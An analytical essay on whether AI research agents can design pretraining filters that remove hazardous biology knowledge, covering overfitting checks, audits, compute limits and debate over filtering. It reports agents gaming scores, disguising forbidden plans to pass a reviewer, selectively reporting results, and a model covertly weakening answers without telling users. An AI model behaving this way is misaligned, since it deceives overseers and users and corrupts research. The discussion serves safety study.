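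Research agents may overfit less than expected. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents used validation scores to improve models on eight tasks. A new agent then had to rebuild each model from a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens, without the validation data. The rebuilt models mostly matched the originals, so the gains had come from general methods. When agents were given the validation data and told to maximise the score by any means, many overfitted badly, and the rebuilt models lost the false gains. Comparing the original and rebuilt models caught every overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9% of those that had not overfitted.

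The same check could work for filters. A short description could tell a new agent to extract technical terms from the target papers and keep those that rarely appear elsewhere, but it would be too short to list the 500 diseases on an exam.

Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the best so far. The agents did at least as well as with exact scores, and the restriction puts a mathematical limit on overfitting. With 5,000 test examples and up to 50 attempts, measured accuracy should be within 2.4 percentage points of the true value at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a secret test with 1,273 questions, the length of WMDP-Bio, would give limits of 4.7 and 9.3 points. Those limits are tight enough to confirm a large effect but not to choose between good filters. The guarantee also covers only questions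 like those in the test, so it can't be used to detect whether the test omits part of the subject.

### Shared blind spots

In *Deep Ignorance*, Llama 3.3 70B chose the blocklist terms, labelled web pages for the classifier and helped to screen the test questions. If Llama failed to recognise hazardous knowledge in lecture transcripts, the blocklist might lack the right terms, the classifier would learn to treat such transcripts as harmless, and a test labelled by Llama would count the classifier's mistakes as correct. O'Brien and colleagues also had an independent reference, a set of papers sorted by experts, which an agent that labelled everything itself would lack.

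In the billion-document example, the filter misses 50,000 hazardous documents. An auditor that misses 5% of hazardous text, with errors independent of the filter's, would overlook 2,500 of these. If the auditor instead missed the same documents as the filter, it would overlook all 50,000 and the filter would appear perfect.

Using another company's model as the auditor helps, but a more reliable check is to hide documents with known labels in the corpus and count how many the filter removes. For a medical filter, doctors could supply several hundred of these documents, including translations, transcripts and pages of slang. The agent should not help choose them.

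### Damage outside the retain tests

Removing more science usually improves the forget score, so a search will tend to remove too much of the science that the retain tests don't cover. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "elvitegravir", an HIV drug. The strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, so it probably removed a lot of ordinary medical text. The paper's school and college biology questions could easily have missed this damage.

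The overall share of text removed can look harmless even when the filter deletes most of one subject. Suppose ordinary virology makes up 2 million of the billion documents, and the filter deletes 1.5 million of them by mistake. Three quarters of the subject is then gone, but the mistake adds only 0.15 percentage points to the overall share removed.

Researchers can look for such losses by sorting a sample of the removed documents by subject and estimating what share of each subject the filter removed. They can then write new tests for the subjects that lost the most. Doing this after the search has finished is best, because an agent that knows which subjects the tests cover can protect those and cut others.

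### Effects that disappear after post-training

A search usually scores base models, because post-training every candidate would take more time and compute. This can favour the wrong filter, because post-training can remove much of a filter's effect on the base model, as Tice and colleagues found when they filtered text about AI.

Filtering can even make a finished assistant less safe. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. That model was much more vulnerable than the other to prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

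Both results concern behaviour, and gaps in knowledge may survive post-training better. But post-training could still teach the model the missing subject if the post-training data isn't filtered too. The developer should therefore run the full post-training on the model trained with the winning filter, an unfiltered model, and a few models whose filters ranked lower. If the ranking changes after post-training, the search was optimising the wrong score.

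### The argument that automated safety research can mislead

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The paper focuses on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on an artificial example shows about a real model. Training agents to win human approval on such tasks teaches them to produce work that looks right, and the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some may be errors no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents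 also produce more work than people can check carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Even correct findings can mislead when someone combines them. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption and would miss the problem if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the problem is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common among agents with the same weights and training data.

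Other sciences correct many of their mistakes through repeated experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think this is too risky for alignment, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Much of this doesn't apply to filtering out knowledge. Researchers can safely ask a model thousands of questions about virology, retrain it on the subject and see how much it learns. If the filter failed, they can fix it before release. This resembles capabilities research, which Bowkis and colleagues contrast with alignment research because its results are easy to measure. Their argument applies more strongly to filtering text about AI misbehaviour, where good answers in test scenarios may not predict what a model will do elsewhere.

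But measurements can't settle every question about a knowledge filter. Someone still has to judge whether a low score on WMDP-Bio means the model couldn't help with an attack, and whether a result from a small model applies to a large one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attacks give only a lower limit on what an attacker could extract, and developers can't correct mistakes in a model after they publish its weights.

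A filter can also look good because its tests share its errors. O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection of papers to train their filter, write the open-book questions and run the main retraining attack. If the collection lacked a dangerous topic, the filter could miss it, and the questions and the attack would probably not reveal the gap. Good results on all three would then be much weaker evidence than three independent successes.

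### The reply from automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner respond by limiting their agents to faults that existing tests can measure. The agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so failing to improve on any one test reduced it to zero. Each agent also had to write a description of its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared that description with the code.

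The researchers chose among the leading methods using a further test that the agents never saw. Because that choice could favour a lucky method, they kept a final check that played no part in selection: Petri, a tool that automatically draws a model into conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Models treated with the chosen methods did better than untreated models on almost every fault. When agents had optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A search for filters should therefore use several different forget tests and exclude at least one of them from all selection decisions.

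The audit for cheating flagged 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Apart from the resubmissions, some agents made training data that imitated a test's format, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. But the agents, the code monitor and the reviewer that confirmed cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher.

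Cheating is also hard to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined 169 research runs known to contain it. The median run had 264 commands, and only one was a cheat. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that a language model reading only the finished paper detected flaws in automated research with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Giving it the logs and code raised this to 74%. The paper also found that two automated research systems favoured experiments with good test scores when deciding what to report, even if the training and validation results were poor. An audit of a filter search should therefore cover every attempt, including discarded ones.

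This is a good answer for problems that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their methods might harm abilities they didn't test, that the benefits might not last through extensive reinforcement learning, and that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Who can handle the labelled text?

Independent checks are dangerous because they expose the hazardous text to more people and models. A labelled collection of this text would give an attacker much of the data needed to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they removed, and researchers must apply for access to the WMDP papers that the team used. A classifier trained on such a collection is sensitive too, because someone could run it over public web pages to find the most hazardous ones.

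This limits which organisations can run the search, since a university group may lack the secure computers or the experts. It also limits which agents they can use. Sending the text to another company's model would put it on that company's servers, and the model might refuse to process it. An agent with internet access could leak the text by accident. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner cut off their agents' internet access, they detected no loss in performance, though they tried this only once. A developer might lose little by running the whole search offline.

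Alternatively, the agent could develop its procedure on medicine, then apply it to the hazardous text without reading any of it. A separate program would handle the documents and return only scores. The agent could then no longer read the documents its classifier got wrong, so people with permission would have to. They would also have to audit the logs, since any log that quoted the documents would be too sensitive to publish.

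## Can automated research go fast enough to affect real models?

An agent can write a new filter in minutes, but testing it still requires training a model. The benefit of automation therefore depends on how much research time goes to labour (planning, coding and reading results) and how much goes to training.

Suppose one cycle of research takes four weeks of labour and four weeks of training. If agents did the labour ten times faster, the cycle would take 4.4 weeks instead of eight. Even if they did the labour instantly, the cycle would still take four weeks, so automating the labour can at most double the pace.

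This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives it, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

where *p* is the share of the time spent on work that can go faster, and *N* is how many times faster it goes. However large *N* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

### Small trials gain the most

The limit is much higher for ten-minute trials. If a researcher spends four hours working on each trial, labour takes 96% of the time and the limit is a 25-fold speedup. An agent that did the same work in ten minutes would finish each trial 12.5 times as fast, and it could work through the night. A *Deep Ignorance* model takes five days to train on 128 chips. If the labour for that run also took five days, the limit would again be a twofold speedup.

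AI researchers expected this pattern before agents could do much of the work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress only 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because most of the time spent on small experiments goes to coding.

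Agents can also save training time by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research problems, including curating pretraining data. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote and ran the code on a single H100. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much chip time to reach a given score. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which testing a pretraining filter doesn't provide.

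### A programme in three stages

A laboratory could test filters on small models, discard most of them, and save the large runs for the best ones. The table shows a possible programme for one with 128 H100 chips.

| Stage | Trials | Model | H100-hours | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 125 million parameters, four seeds | 670 | 3 days |
| Middle | 30 | 1.8 billion parameters | 8,100 | 3 days |
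| Large | 3 | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 47,000 | 15 days |

In the first stage, five agents would each run 200 trials in sequence, with ten minutes of thinking and ten minutes of training per trial. They would compare filters by loss. The middle stage would add exams in a proxy domain such as medicine. In the last stage, the laboratory would train one model on unfiltered data and two on data filtered with the best filters, then measure how readily further training restores the missing knowledge.

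The programme would take about 56,000 H100-hours, or $220,000 at $4 an hour. This leaves out expert labelling, post-training and the agents themselves.

The three large runs take 15 of the programme's 21 days. Even if the agents thought instantly, this would save only about a day and a half. If they also needed 2.3 times less training in the first two stages, as in *TasteVal*, the programme would still take more than two weeks. Tripling the number of chips would help more, because the three large runs could then happen at the same time and finish in five days.

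A researcher who ran two small trials a day would need about two years of working days for the first stage alone, so in practice a team without agents would try only a few dozen filters. Automation would therefore mostly let a laboratory test more filters in the time available. The extra trials are useful only if the filters' order in small-model trials is roughly right.

### How often can the small models be wrong?

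Suppose the small models put two randomly chosen filters in the wrong order with probability *e*. If the filters' scores on small and large models together follow a bell curve, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

*r* = sin(π(½ − *e*))

The best of 1,000 filters tested on the small models should score about 3.24 standard deviations above the average filter. On the large model, its expected lead over the average is *r* times that.

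| Pairs in the wrong order | Expected lead on the large model (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 1.0 |
| 45% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 |

At an error rate of 50%, the small trials are worthless because they rank filters no better than chance. They stop being a good substitute for large runs at about 44%. Above that rate, the winner of the thousand small trials has an expected lead of less than 0.56, which is the lead a laboratory could expect if it skipped the small trials, tested two random filters on large models and kept the better one.

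The error rate in *DataDecide* was about 20%, and it would probably be higher for similar filters. The formula also assumes random errors. If agents find filters that exploit a flaw in the small test, the filters at the top of the ranking could be worse than average on a large model, and running more trials would only find more such filters.

The large runs protect against this, but they take time. If each of the two finalists had an independent 50% chance of failing, both would fail a quarter of the time, and the laboratory would need another ten days to test two replacements.

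### The deadline

A developer has to settle the filter before the main pretraining run starts. If they tightened it halfway through, the model would already have learned from the documents that the earlier version missed. Developers also settle other pretraining choices in advance. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says companies want to be sure they have the right method before they commit to a long and costly run.

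Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training for longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that limit around 2027 if current trends continue.

A developer might start a training run every January, finish it in March and release the model in June. If testers discover in June that the filter missed lecture transcripts about virology, an agent might repair the filter that afternoon, but the next run wouldn't start until January, so the corrected model would reach users a year after the discovery.

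Frequent releases don't necessarily shorten this wait, because some new releases, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, don't involve new pretraining. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only six weeks after GPT-5.4, but a short gap like this doesn't show that a model was pretrained again. Midtraining lets a developer add text sooner, such as examples of AI behaving well, but not erase what the model already knows.

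The deadline is stricter for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded a model, a better filter helps only with its successors. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, according to AsiaOne. Those eleven days would have been too short for the three large runs in the programme above.

Safeguards added in post-training are easier to revise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training a separate model for safety from the pretrained checkpoint, then transferring what it learned, along with the abilities of another model, to the final model. A developer could repeat that process without pretraining again. Beam's planned filters for individual harms, however, can only be applied to future training data.

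A three-week programme fits inside a three-month training run, so researchers could develop the next model's filter while the current model trains. But agents can't shorten the wait to see how that filter performs at full size. A developer that pretrains one leading model a year gets one full-size result a year, no matter how many small trials it runs in between.

### Does automation help research on ability more?

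Researchers who choose data to make models more capable use the same agents and small models, but their scores respond much sooner than safety scores do. *AutoData* cites an experiment in which switching from one public corpus, FineWeb-Edu, to another, ClimbMix, cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 27%. A small run can detect an improvement of that size, and it measures something close to what the researchers want. In safety filtering, a small model's loss on virology is a less direct measure of whether a large model could help with a weapon.

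Research on ability needs large confirming runs too, but developers already pay for them. A filter study has to compete for the same chips. If automation also brings forward each new generation of models, filter researchers will have less time between runs. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. [That figure covers all such work, so it doesn't show how much of the gain went to safety.]

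Automation could also narrow the gap, for two reasons. Experiments on small models can at least reveal large differences between safety filters. Agents are also cheaper than people. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. The savings would help a safety team with few people more than a company that already employs hundreds.

Small models can also mislead researchers who study ability, as Mohri and colleagues found with quality filters. One researcher interviewed for Forethought suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard part of post-training, might have done nothing for GPT-2.

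How fast automated research can go depends heavily on how far labour can replace computation in experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, since nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

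Automation will probably widen the gap for filters that remove hazardous knowledge, unless developers reserve chips for the large runs. The outlook is better for adding examples of good AI behaviour, because researchers can test those late in training with about 1% of a full run's compute.

### Constraints on outside researchers

Few groups outside AI companies can do this work. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research on filtering is rare because it is expensive and slow. She said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources but reveal little about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright concerns.

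The most helpful study would measure how the effects of filtering change with model size, but a lack of compute has already delayed it. In 2026, another researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance* said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, O'Brien's new laboratory, wanted to run this study but didn't have enough chips. The researcher hoped to start that year, though perhaps not until the second half.

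The next useful model size is 30 billion parameters. Training one model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 75,000 H100-hours. At $4 an hour, training both a filtered and an unfiltered model would cost about $600,000, more than the computing contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*.

Restrictions on the agents are a newer obstacle. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing leading language models. The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), gave "building pretraining pipelines" as an example. Fable would still answer such requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the limits visible after researchers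 objected.

Hidden limits would be especially harmful in a search for filters. If an agent deliberately wrote weak code, the researchers might conclude that the idea behind it was bad.

The visible limits have since interrupted some safety research. O'Brien says that Fable can launch and monitor his training runs, but that its safeguards flag ambitious attempts to make the infrastructure more efficient, especially analyzing records of how chips spend their time. A weaker Opus model can take over, and he doesn't yet know how much this will affect his work. The restriction is awkward for a group short of compute, which has the most to gain from using its chips efficiently.

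Research on filters for biological hazards could face a broader restriction. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Fable's safeguards block a large fraction of requests in subjects such as virology. They check the files the model reads as well as the user's message, so an agent sorting virology papers could trigger them even if its instructions were harmless. Switching to another model is off by default on the interface developers use to build agents, so an unattended search could stop at the first flagged document unless someone had set up a fallback.

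Open-weight models are an alternative. O'Brien hasn't tried them, because he finds Claude's safeguards less trouble than moving his team's custom tools to another model.

### Is filtering worth the effort?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and broader filters gave mixed results. Wei wrote that more research might have improved the broader filters, but that success would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

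Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, partly because it can easily update them to block new jailbreaks. The deadline strengthens this argument, because a company can improve a classifier on its own servers at any time, whereas a better pretraining filter can't be used until the next pretraining run.

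One commenter in the online discussion that followed went further, arguing that even a perfect filter would leave the dangerous knowledge on the web, where an agent could find it. The developer would therefore need to train the agent not to use that knowledge, or monitor the agent closely. If either worked, the commenter argued, the filter would be unnecessary.

That reasoning fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computer. It is also too strong for models that stay on a company's servers, because monitoring can fail. Wei accepts that a model without the knowledge would be safer if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights. An imperfect filter can still be useful as a second defence.

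The researcher who described the compute shortage asked for more evidence before people gave up on filtering. Wei had not said how sophisticated the filters were, how much ordinary biology knowledge the models lost, or whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. The researcher said that in *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the removed text with general biology text had prevented most of the damage. Other commenters wondered how Wei's account fitted with the positive results that Chen and colleagues had published at Anthropic in August 2025. One suspected that the company had moved to cheaper methods without finding strong evidence against filtering.

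The same researcher proposed a way to avoid much of the damage to science. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and give most users an assistant built from it. The developer would then train a second copy of the model on the removed material and offer it only to registered biologists. This would work only for models the developer hosts itself, and it would require extra training and a decision about who qualifies.

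Wei gives no measurements, so we can't tell from his statement how much biology a good filter has to remove. But he does identify a bigger problem than the price of a search, which is that a model that is bad at biology could lose many legitimate users. A $220,000 search would be a minor expense for a company training a leading model. Automation makes the search cheaper, but it reduces the loss of users only if it finds filters that separate weapons knowledge from ordinary science more precisely. Rathi and Radford see room for improvement because their classifier removes tokens related to a subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove only those that directly improve a dangerous ability. Wei also thinks the tradeoff could be different for text with little legitimate use outside a narrow field, such as papers on how to control untrustworthy AI systems.
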